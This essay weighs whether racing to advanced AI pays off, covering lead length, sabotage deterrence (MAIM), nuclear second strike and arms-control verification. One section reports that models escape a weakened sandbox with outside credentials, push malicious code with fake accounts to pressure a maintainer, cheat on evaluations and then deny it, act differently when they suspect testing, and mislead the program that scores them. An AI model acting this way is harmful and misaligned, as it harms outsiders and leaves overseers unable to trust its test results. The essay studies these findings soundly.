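Recent models have become much better at finding weaknesses in software. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations and released the same model to the public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known flaws and missed about 190, while Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, rediscovered 81.3 percent and missed about 340.

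Rivals share much of this ability. A security firm reported that the other leading models it tested had, between them, found five in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The advantage also fades with use, because a flaw is useless to an attacker once someone fixes it. Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to cybersecurity firms so that they could patch the flaws it found. The company could in theory have exploited those flaws itself, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos*.

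Extra warheads aimed at cities soon add almost nothing, but advances in AI could keep gaining value for some time, because a model that speeds up AI research would bring the next advance closer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate covers an internal model somewhat stronger than Mythos 5.2. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling.

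Suppose a developer is four months ahead and AI lets it work at 1.9 times its old pace, while its rival gets no help from AI. After a year it will be almost 15 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If the rival's own models let it work at 1.5 times its old pace, the lead grows only to about 9 months. So a research advantage turns into a long lead only if rivals lack similar tools.

AI does worse at research whose success is hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-led study, gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing, and six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and both stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers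 knew that AI had written the papers, which may have biased them, and two papers are a small sample. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found similar evidence on a much larger scale. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with human researchers' work in the same fields and found that the models' main weakness was turning a promising direction into a concrete approach.

Anthropic also gave up part of the research advantage when training Mythos 5.2 by limiting gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. It says this did not affect related abilities such as coding. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that the company wanted to stay below the level at which its own safety policy would class the model as a greater risk. A developer can improve the abilities customers pay for while holding back some of those that add most to the danger.

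The commercial gains are visible but hard to value. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that it put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check in 30 hours. Yet Anthropic charges less for it than for its predecessor. Lower running costs may explain the price cut, but a developer with no close rivals would have less reason to pass the savings on.

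### How long a lead lasts

DeepSeek took four months to release a competitor to OpenAI's first reasoning model. Models from a single company can overtake each other even faster. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and three weeks later released Opus 5.5, which matched or exceeded it on many tests. Mythos 5.2 followed seven weeks later. At this pace, the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner imagines would span at least five versions of Mythos.

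Followers have some advantages over leaders. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites an argument by Miles Brundage and a coauthor that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier cost more than catching up to it. Followers can also copy a better model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They can get those answers by paying to use the better model. Anthropic says that imitators do this to its model Claude on an industrial scale, and that its newest defenses cut the data they collect by 90 to 99 percent. If imitators could make up the difference by collecting for longer, they would need 10 to 100 times as long, which could turn a gap of weeks into one of years. But they may find a way around the defenses or copy another company's model.

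Theft would close the gap faster, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which can hold off a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and moving up to 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. A thief would still need the skill and the computers to run the model and improve it.

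When rivals can copy a more capable model, its builder benefits less from developing it but takes the same risk. The first builder pays for the research and risks losing control of the new model, and a rival then gets much the same model for less money. If the rival is less careful, the builder has also made the world more dangerous for itself.

### Could any lead be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage would change the calculation. If one step raised the developer's advantage from 10 to 100, the step would be worth taking even if it also raised the chance of losing control from 5 percent to almost 50 percent.

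In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to run together:

1. Some possible AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
3. The United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to get it is the best American strategy even after rivals respond.

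The first claim may well be true, but an American government has a selfish reason to race only if the last two are true. Mateusz doubts them partly because much stronger powers have often failed to impose their will on weaker opponents. The United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have resisted most attempts at contact.

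These examples show how hard it is to impose a political order without unacceptable losses. They are less relevant to a state that only wants to disarm a rival. North Sentinel is also a weak example because outsiders have little to gain from controlling it. Aschenbrenner cites the defeat of the Iraqi army in 1991, which shows that a technological lead can help a state destroy an opponent's forces quickly. This precedent is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

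Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether there is a threshold that would let whoever crosses it dominate everyone who has not, as advocates of racing seem to assume. Perhaps only the distance between rivals matters. If AI comes in levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics may be too slow for even a brilliant AI to produce them before a rival catches up.

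The best reply is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. The estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup makes this more believable than it was in 2025, although the estimate concerns one company, and its rivals have powerful models too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country can use a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI, and that the very fast progress needed to gain such an advantage also makes losing control more likely.

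They express the dispute as payoffs to one country, starting with the view they oppose, and stress that only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| Outcome | The case for racing | With the added dangers of a race | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns are prisoner's dilemmas. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that in the last column racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing and restraint both yield 3 if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0, so a country that sees any chance of its rival racing should race too.

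Their conclusion also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the numbers in the last column are right, and the rival races with probability *a* if the country races and *b* if it holds back. Racing then yields 3 − 2*a* on average, and restraint yields 3 − 3*b*. Restraint is better if *b* is less than two thirds of *a*, meaning that holding back lowers the chance that the rival races by more than a third. A drop that large is a lot to expect if both sides choose in secret, but reasonable if they can watch each other for years.

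A race with no decisive winner could still leave both sides worse off than before. Each would have taken on the risks of rapid development, and Mateusz expects they might end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with neither daring to strike and both fighting through proxies.

### Do stronger models behave worse?

If risk rose steadily with capability, stronger models should misbehave more often. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5 when the model attacked an unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's human maintainer into accepting it. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the model at first ruled out one line of attack because it would cause real harm, but later wrote in its reasoning that the consequences were real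 and carried on.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation with up to 16 added clues that the target was a real outsider. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, but when allowed to continue the task, it attacked in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do during a long task.

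They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran a different test, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, and Anthropic counted how often a model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox. The table lists Anthropic's models roughly in order of release.

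| Model | Used credentials or files outside the sandbox | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | – | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | – | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | – |

The rate of attacks rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in models that were at least as capable on many tasks. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose instead, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier AISI study found no trend with capability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models cheated, but the stronger ones were no more likely to. AISI concluded that cheating depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

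So unsafe behavior doesn't necessarily rise with capability. But some of the low rates are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. When GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, such as difficulty carrying the attack out, and seldom the harm. A more capable successor can overcome such obstacles, which may be why the later OpenAI models attacked more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could be hurt.

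Newer models also recognize tests more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2 percent of AISI's runs, while later Anthropic models did so much more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of test scenarios, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 3 percent, a tenth of what users should expect.

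Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the decline comes from this and how much from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about it. Other figures suggest awareness is not the whole explanation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), forum user cheema collects Anthropic's estimates of how often a model's belief that it was being tested influenced one of its choices. The estimates are 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were about equally aware, yet Mythos 5.1 broke out of the sandbox six times as often. The comparison is rough because the awareness figures come from different tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic has not reported how much a model's behavior changes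 when it suspects a test.

Even if a newer model really does fail less often, it may not be less risky. The failure rate in Anthropic's sandbox fell by a factor of about 13 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If each failure of the newer model did 13 times as much damage, or if people trusted it with 13 times as many dangerous tasks, the expected harm would be the same. Mowshowitz made this point about the first Mythos model, which Anthropic considered both its best aligned model and the one whose failures would be most dangerous.

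Anthropic's risk rating moved in the opposite direction from its test results. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the summer's incidents. The rating stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

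### How large do experts think the risk is?

No sandbox test measures the chance of a catastrophe, so a builder must rely on judgment. The estimates from Amodei, Musk, Shah and the surveys that Roussel and colleagues used are all roughly 10 percent or more. In the opening example, the developer's position is worth 5 if the risk is 5 percent, nothing if it is 10 percent, and −5 if it is 15 percent. People who agree about the stakes but not the risk can therefore disagree about whether the developer should have built even its current model.

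The estimates also cover all or much of AI's future, while a builder deciding whether to take one more step needs to know how much the risk changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's ratings come closer to showing this because the company updates them with new models, but a move from "very low" to "low" could mean a tenth of a percentage point or several points.

A developer that doesn't know how much risk a step adds should use its average estimate. Suppose it thinks the next model has a 90 percent chance of adding no risk and a 10 percent chance of adding 20 points. The average is 2 points, slightly more than the 1.9 the step can justify, so the developer should hold back even though the model is probably no more dangerous than the last one. Evidence that risk has not risen so far is therefore not enough without good reason to rule out a large jump.

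### Can capability buy safety?

Advocates of racing can reply that a stronger model may lower the risk. Researchers can study only the models they have, and what they learn from weak models may not apply to strong ones. Strong models could also do safety research. A step that lowers the risk passes the test even if it adds little advantage.

Some protections have improved along with the models. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested. It may also be getting harder to oversee what models do on their own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder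 to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Companies are counting on AI to do much of the safety work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that they have in effect admitted they will have to hand this work to AI once AI systems improve themselves. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that does this research as well as people do, and that people would trust to do it more than they trust themselves.

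The best evidence that this could work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covers ten kinds of bad behavior that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Teams of five AI agents, all running on Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, retrained a small model for about 30 minutes, and got a score from a separate program. It then tried again after seeing what had worked for the others.

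On all ten problems, the top method also improved behavior on a test the agents had not been told about, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test about 150 methods per problem and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

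In a further experiment, a weaker model improved a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding ways to retrain an early version of Opus 4.8, which reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't clearly support racing. If existing models can make the next one safer, a developer can get much of the safety benefit by using them before it advances further.

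The agents succeeded on problems that came with a score. Someone still has to decide what to measure, as the forum user frmsaul points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), and the most dangerous failures may be ones nobody has yet seen or built a test for. Models are much weaker at this kind of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other people and 50 percent for a coin toss.

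Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that checked its plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But if an automated researcher were better at hiding its cheating and worked on a problem without a reliable score, its developer could end up believing that a dangerous model was safe.

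Chen and colleagues worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so experiments to study them would take days too. Suppose AI makes capability research 1.9 times as fast and safety research only 1.5 times as fast. By the time the next model arrives, safety researchers would have done about 79 percent as much work as they would have without AI's help. Under these assumptions, more capable AI would improve safety only if developers shifted people and computers to safety research or waited longer between models.

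Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety research also tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. Even perfect alignment would prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they describe. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. If each of the five had an independent 2 percent chance of happening, the total risk would be 9.6 percent, and solving alignment would lower it only to 7.8 percent.

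A long lead would give a developer time for safety work. A company four months ahead of its rivals could spend three of those months on safety and still finish first, if it had measured its lead correctly and nobody stole the model in the meantime.

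## Can states deter or check on each other in an AI race?

A country can still launch its nuclear missiles after its cities are destroyed, but it may have no way to retaliate after losing a race to superintelligence. Tan sees this as the central difference between the two races, because the leader in AI has nothing to fear from a rival without a second strike. Strategists have looked to three substitutes for a second strike: sabotaging a rival's AI before it works, relying on existing nuclear arsenals, and making agreements that each side can verify.

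### Sabotage before the rival finishes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed the best-known substitute, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has reason to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance because a rival that controls its superintelligence can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. They therefore expect a state that sees such a project coming to try to disable it.

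The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A rival state could respond by spying, then escalate to secretly sabotaging a training run, openly attacking data centers with malicious software, and finally bombing them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the targets are vulnerable. Leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

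Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default because states already have the motive and the means for sabotage. To make it stable, they want states to tell each other what would provoke sabotage, respond in small steps, build data centers far from cities, and eventually accept inspections. If every state expected its rivals to notice and stop a bid for dominance, none would have much reason to attempt one.

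The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two threats work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | Using nuclear weapons | Trying to build dominant AI |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the AI is finished |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project, at least for a time |
| What must stay vulnerable | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
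| What each side must detect | An attack | A rival's progress in research |

MAD discouraged the superpowers from using their nuclear weapons but let them keep building more. MAIM would discourage states from building a superintelligence, which makes sense if, as Hunter Ash argues, building it and using it are almost the same act. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with either, but decided against it.

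### What sabotage does to the payoffs

The forum model helps explain the appeal of MAIM. With a 20 percent chance of losing control, a side that paused while its rival built had an average payoff of −26, compared with −18 if it joined the race. Suppose the side that pauses can also sabotage its rival's project, and successful sabotage returns both payoffs to 0. If sabotage works with probability *m* and attempting it lowers the saboteur's payoff by 2, pausing now yields −26(1 − *m*) − 2. This is better than joining when *m* is above about 38 percent, so a state that is good enough at sabotage would no longer have to race just because its rival did.

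The downside of sabotage matters as much as its success rate. If sabotage had a 20 percent chance of starting a war as bad as losing control (−90), that risk would lower its expected payoff by 18, and no success rate would make it better than joining the race. Sabotage is also less attractive when AI is safer. If the chance of losing control were 5 percent and attempting sabotage lowered the expected payoff by 2, it would have to work more than 82 percent of the time to be better than racing.

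The threat of sabotage may not deter the builder. At a 5 percent risk, building alone was worth 5. If the project costs 1 to run and sabotage only ends it, the builder should still try unless the chance of sabotage is above 80 percent. If the rival instead threatened a blow that would cost the builder 45, an 8 percent chance of it would be enough to deter.

Three RAND researchers made this objection in March 2025, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They pointed out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it might as well continue and hope its program survives. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to deter. A state that kept building would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might choose less provocative methods, and would warn everyone else by refusing to stop. They are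 right that successful sabotage prevents a superintelligence even if the threat of sabotage did not. But MAIM would then depend on repeated successful sabotage, whereas MAD has lasted for decades without either side having to carry out its threat.

### The trouble with red lines

Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND researchers, also doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that computing power is currently very centralized, which makes it fairly easy to sabotage. Both points may be true. Saboteurs could delay one project by hitting a few buildings, but a determined government could move the work to the remaining chips. It might also use hardened underground centers or spread training across many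 sites, though Delaney expects such defenses to take a lot of time and money to prepare. Saboteurs could also plant malicious code, or claim to have done so, and leave the builder unable to trust its own models.

A second difficulty is knowing when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows what counts as crossing the line. Delaney describes how a state could add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step would seem worth a war. Even full automation of AI research has no clear starting date, since AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic while people were still in charge.

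Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know which drone or jet a NATO country would shoot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO countries wouldn't shoot down any. These are fair examples, but both sides can see a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace. A laboratory that lets AI make 90% of its research decisions instead of 80% may look the same from outside.

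Sabotage also has to come in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says any such plan assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt some stage of progress before superintelligence arrives. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks recursive self-improvement might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. The RAND researchers worried that the first state to reach superintelligence could prevent its rival's attack.

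They also feared that this uncertainty would make both sides nervous. If each knew it might have only weeks to act, each would study the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Sarah Kreps draws an unusual conclusion from the same concern in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers. She thinks the most dangerous time is when nobody can tell how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners. A faster race would also leave less time to verify anything, and rivals in a hurry have little reason to be open.

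### Vulnerable or resilient?

MAIM requires each state to leave its AI projects open to attack, which makes it hard to protect them from theft. Delaney says that someone who favors MAIM might support stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into projects and disrupt them. The same security gaps would let a rival steal the model. *Against racing to AGI* is open to carefully designed deterrence, but notes that deterrence would become unstable if projects hardened themselves against cyberattack.

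Mazarr prefers to make AI industries hard to destroy. He argues that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of MAD, which rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first, because MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch them closely, stay roughly level, and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) similarly argues for an AI industry that can survive an attack and for defenses against new AI-enabled weapons.

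This approach makes sense if, as Mazarr expects, superintelligence arrives unevenly and over many years, so that no single moment decides the contest. If a short lead could be decisive, resilience would protect the leader's project and give the laggard even more reason to attack early. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race itself creates this temptation, with or without the MAIM doctrine. But they also want international norms to accept sabotage more readily, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

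Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would work, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result. But they show that MAIM can fail at several points even if the reasoning at each is fairly strong.

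### Nuclear weapons as a backstop

If sabotage failed and a rival gained a superintelligence it could control, a nuclear-armed state that lost the race would still have its missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks those missiles would keep it safe from conquest. He gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and far fewer warheads, but which the United States can't safely invade. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Now it is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one.

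How far this helps the loser depends on what is at stake. Suppose a state would lose 10 by being dominated and 90 in a nuclear war. If it were certain to be dominated without making a nuclear threat, and the threat would work unless it led to war, the state could accept up to an 11 percent risk of war. If it saw only a one in four chance that the rival would try to dominate it, the limit would fall to about 3 percent. To protect a distant ally it valued at 0.5, the state could accept a risk of only about half a percent.

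Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, use the war in Ukraine to make the same point. The United States did not threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over the invasion because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify the risk. They expect that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner could fight and win many wars in other countries without fearing a nuclear response.

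Nuclear arsenals therefore reduce the prize for winning an AI race, without removing it, and make losing less frightening. They also make it harder to sabotage a rival's AI development. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, observes that the American and Chinese arsenals probably discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, though smaller or deniable attacks might not provoke a nuclear reply.

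Nuclear weapons are no help against an AI that has escaped its builder. Retaliation deters a government because the government can choose not to attack, but losing control of an AI is not a choice, and the escaped system may not care whether its builder's cities are destroyed. A nuclear state could instead threaten the project before it was finished, which would be an extreme form of MAIM.

### Could AI find the submarines?

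Nuclear deterrence works only if the weapons would survive an attack. Aschenbrenner imagines a superintelligence using better sensors to find a rival's nuclear forces and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think AI probably won't undermine nuclear deterrence, but in a 2026 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, they said that if it did, it could give a state an unrivaled ability to coerce others.

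Submarines are the hardest part of the problem for an attacker. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found only one real improvement, which is that AI can pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of the sea somewhat better. That gain is gradual and poses no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can hide today. One physical reason, according to Goldstein and Salib, is that moving seawater limits how much usable information about an engine's noise can reach a distant listener. Better software can't recover information that doesn't reach the listener. Sanchez's conclusion is less reassuring for a country whose submarines are already easy to hear, and China's are noisier than America's.

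An attacker also has to find nearly all of the submarines at once. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would destroy all ten only 60 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent, at least one would survive about one time in ten. The chances wouldn't actually be independent, because a tracking method that worked on one submarine would probably work on the rest. That could make a perfect strike more likely, but one mistaken assumption could also leave the whole fleet intact. Fearon stresses that nobody could test such a strike in advance. An AI could simulate it many times and still have no evidence that the simulation was accurate.

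Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are hard to hack because they use old technology and are not networked, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. Fearon suggests isolating these systems more strictly and using printed tables of random codes. He adds that disabling a rival's communications would only give the attacker time, and that it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

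### Could it stop the missiles?

The strongest case that AI could make a first strike work relies on missile defense to intercept any surviving weapons launched in retaliation. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, agrees that current defenses are grossly inadequate. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would reduce its chance of getting through to about 4 percent, but 11 warheads would use up all the interceptors. There would still be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 11 got through.

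Pimpale expects AI to cut costs enough for a superpower to field thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space on an ordinary defense budget. The attacker also might not need to hunt for mobile launchers, because Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* warns that a large enough gap in AI could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s.

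Suppose 50 warheads survive a first strike. If the defender fired eight interceptors at each, and each interceptor's chances were independent, it would stop every warhead about 92 percent of the time. That would take 400 interceptors, which is well within Pimpale's numbers. But if each warhead came with ten convincing decoys, the defender would need 4,400. Missiles that change course unpredictably would make the defender's job even harder. Fearon points out that a threatened state could also smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or leave them on the seabed, where even a perfect missile shield couldn't stop them.

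Russia is already developing weapons to protect its ability to retaliate. Fearon links Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, to fears about American missile defenses. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* describes a similar motive for Burevestnik, which could fly long, winding routes around radar. That 2026 study notes that experts don't expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, so Russia is preparing for a threat that hasn't arrived. It finds the missile's effect on stability ambiguous.

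The best objection to Fearon comes from *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, which argues that today's arsenals only give a laggard time to build more resilient ones, and that without comparable AI the laggard would eventually be unable to keep up. Fearon replies that the leader faces delays too, since it takes time to turn even a brilliant design into factories, weapons and trained crews. The cheapest countermeasures are also simple. A government can send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons in a day, while its rival would need years to launch 100,000 interceptors in full view. So a disarming strike looks implausible for now and would probably require a lead of many years, though an arsenal that nobody improved during those years would be much less safe.

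### What fear would do first

A government may act on a fear of losing its ability to retaliate even if that ability is secure. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, the more decisive each side believes such an attack would be, the less suspicion it needs before it strikes first. If AI convinced both sides that a first strike could work, a fairly small fear of attack might be enough to start a war, even if submarines were as well hidden as before.

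Goldstein and Salib describe how a frightened government might protect its nuclear deterrent. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, so a government afraid that a drone could kill the president might give that power to more people. Others might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop them. A weak state could threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. Each of these would make retaliation more certain, but would also make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

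The fear could also lead to an attack on the AI project itself. Mueller emphasizes that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. He compares a country facing a decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, which went to war because its prospects in peace looked worse. If he is right, officials and executives who describe AGI as a decisive weapon are making a preventive attack more likely, especially when their own country is ahead.

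A leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to use a decisive advantage, but the promise would be hard to believe because nobody could enforce it once the leader had that advantage. Delaney suggests building the promise into the AI by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement that lacked the same rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could help prove that a state's AI work doesn't threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents. Either approach would be difficult to specify. For example, the owner of a program that tracks whales by sound may learn something from it about tracking submarines.

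### Counting missiles and counting chips

How much checking an agreement needs depends on the game. In a stag hunt, inspections only have to make each side confident enough that the other has stopped, but in a prisoner's dilemma even perfect inspections must be backed by a penalty. In the forum model with a 5 percent risk, a lone builder gains 5. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, and the cheats kept their gains, the penalty would have to exceed 10, the value of winning.

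Nuclear agreements had the advantage of covering physical objects, such as silos and submarines, that satellites can count. When a treaty banned the SS-20 but not another Soviet missile that looked like it from outside, inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that any trained expert can repeat a neutron measurement and compare it with an agreed standard, but no comparable test shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Methods for reading a model's inner workings are too immature to settle an argument between governments that distrust each other.

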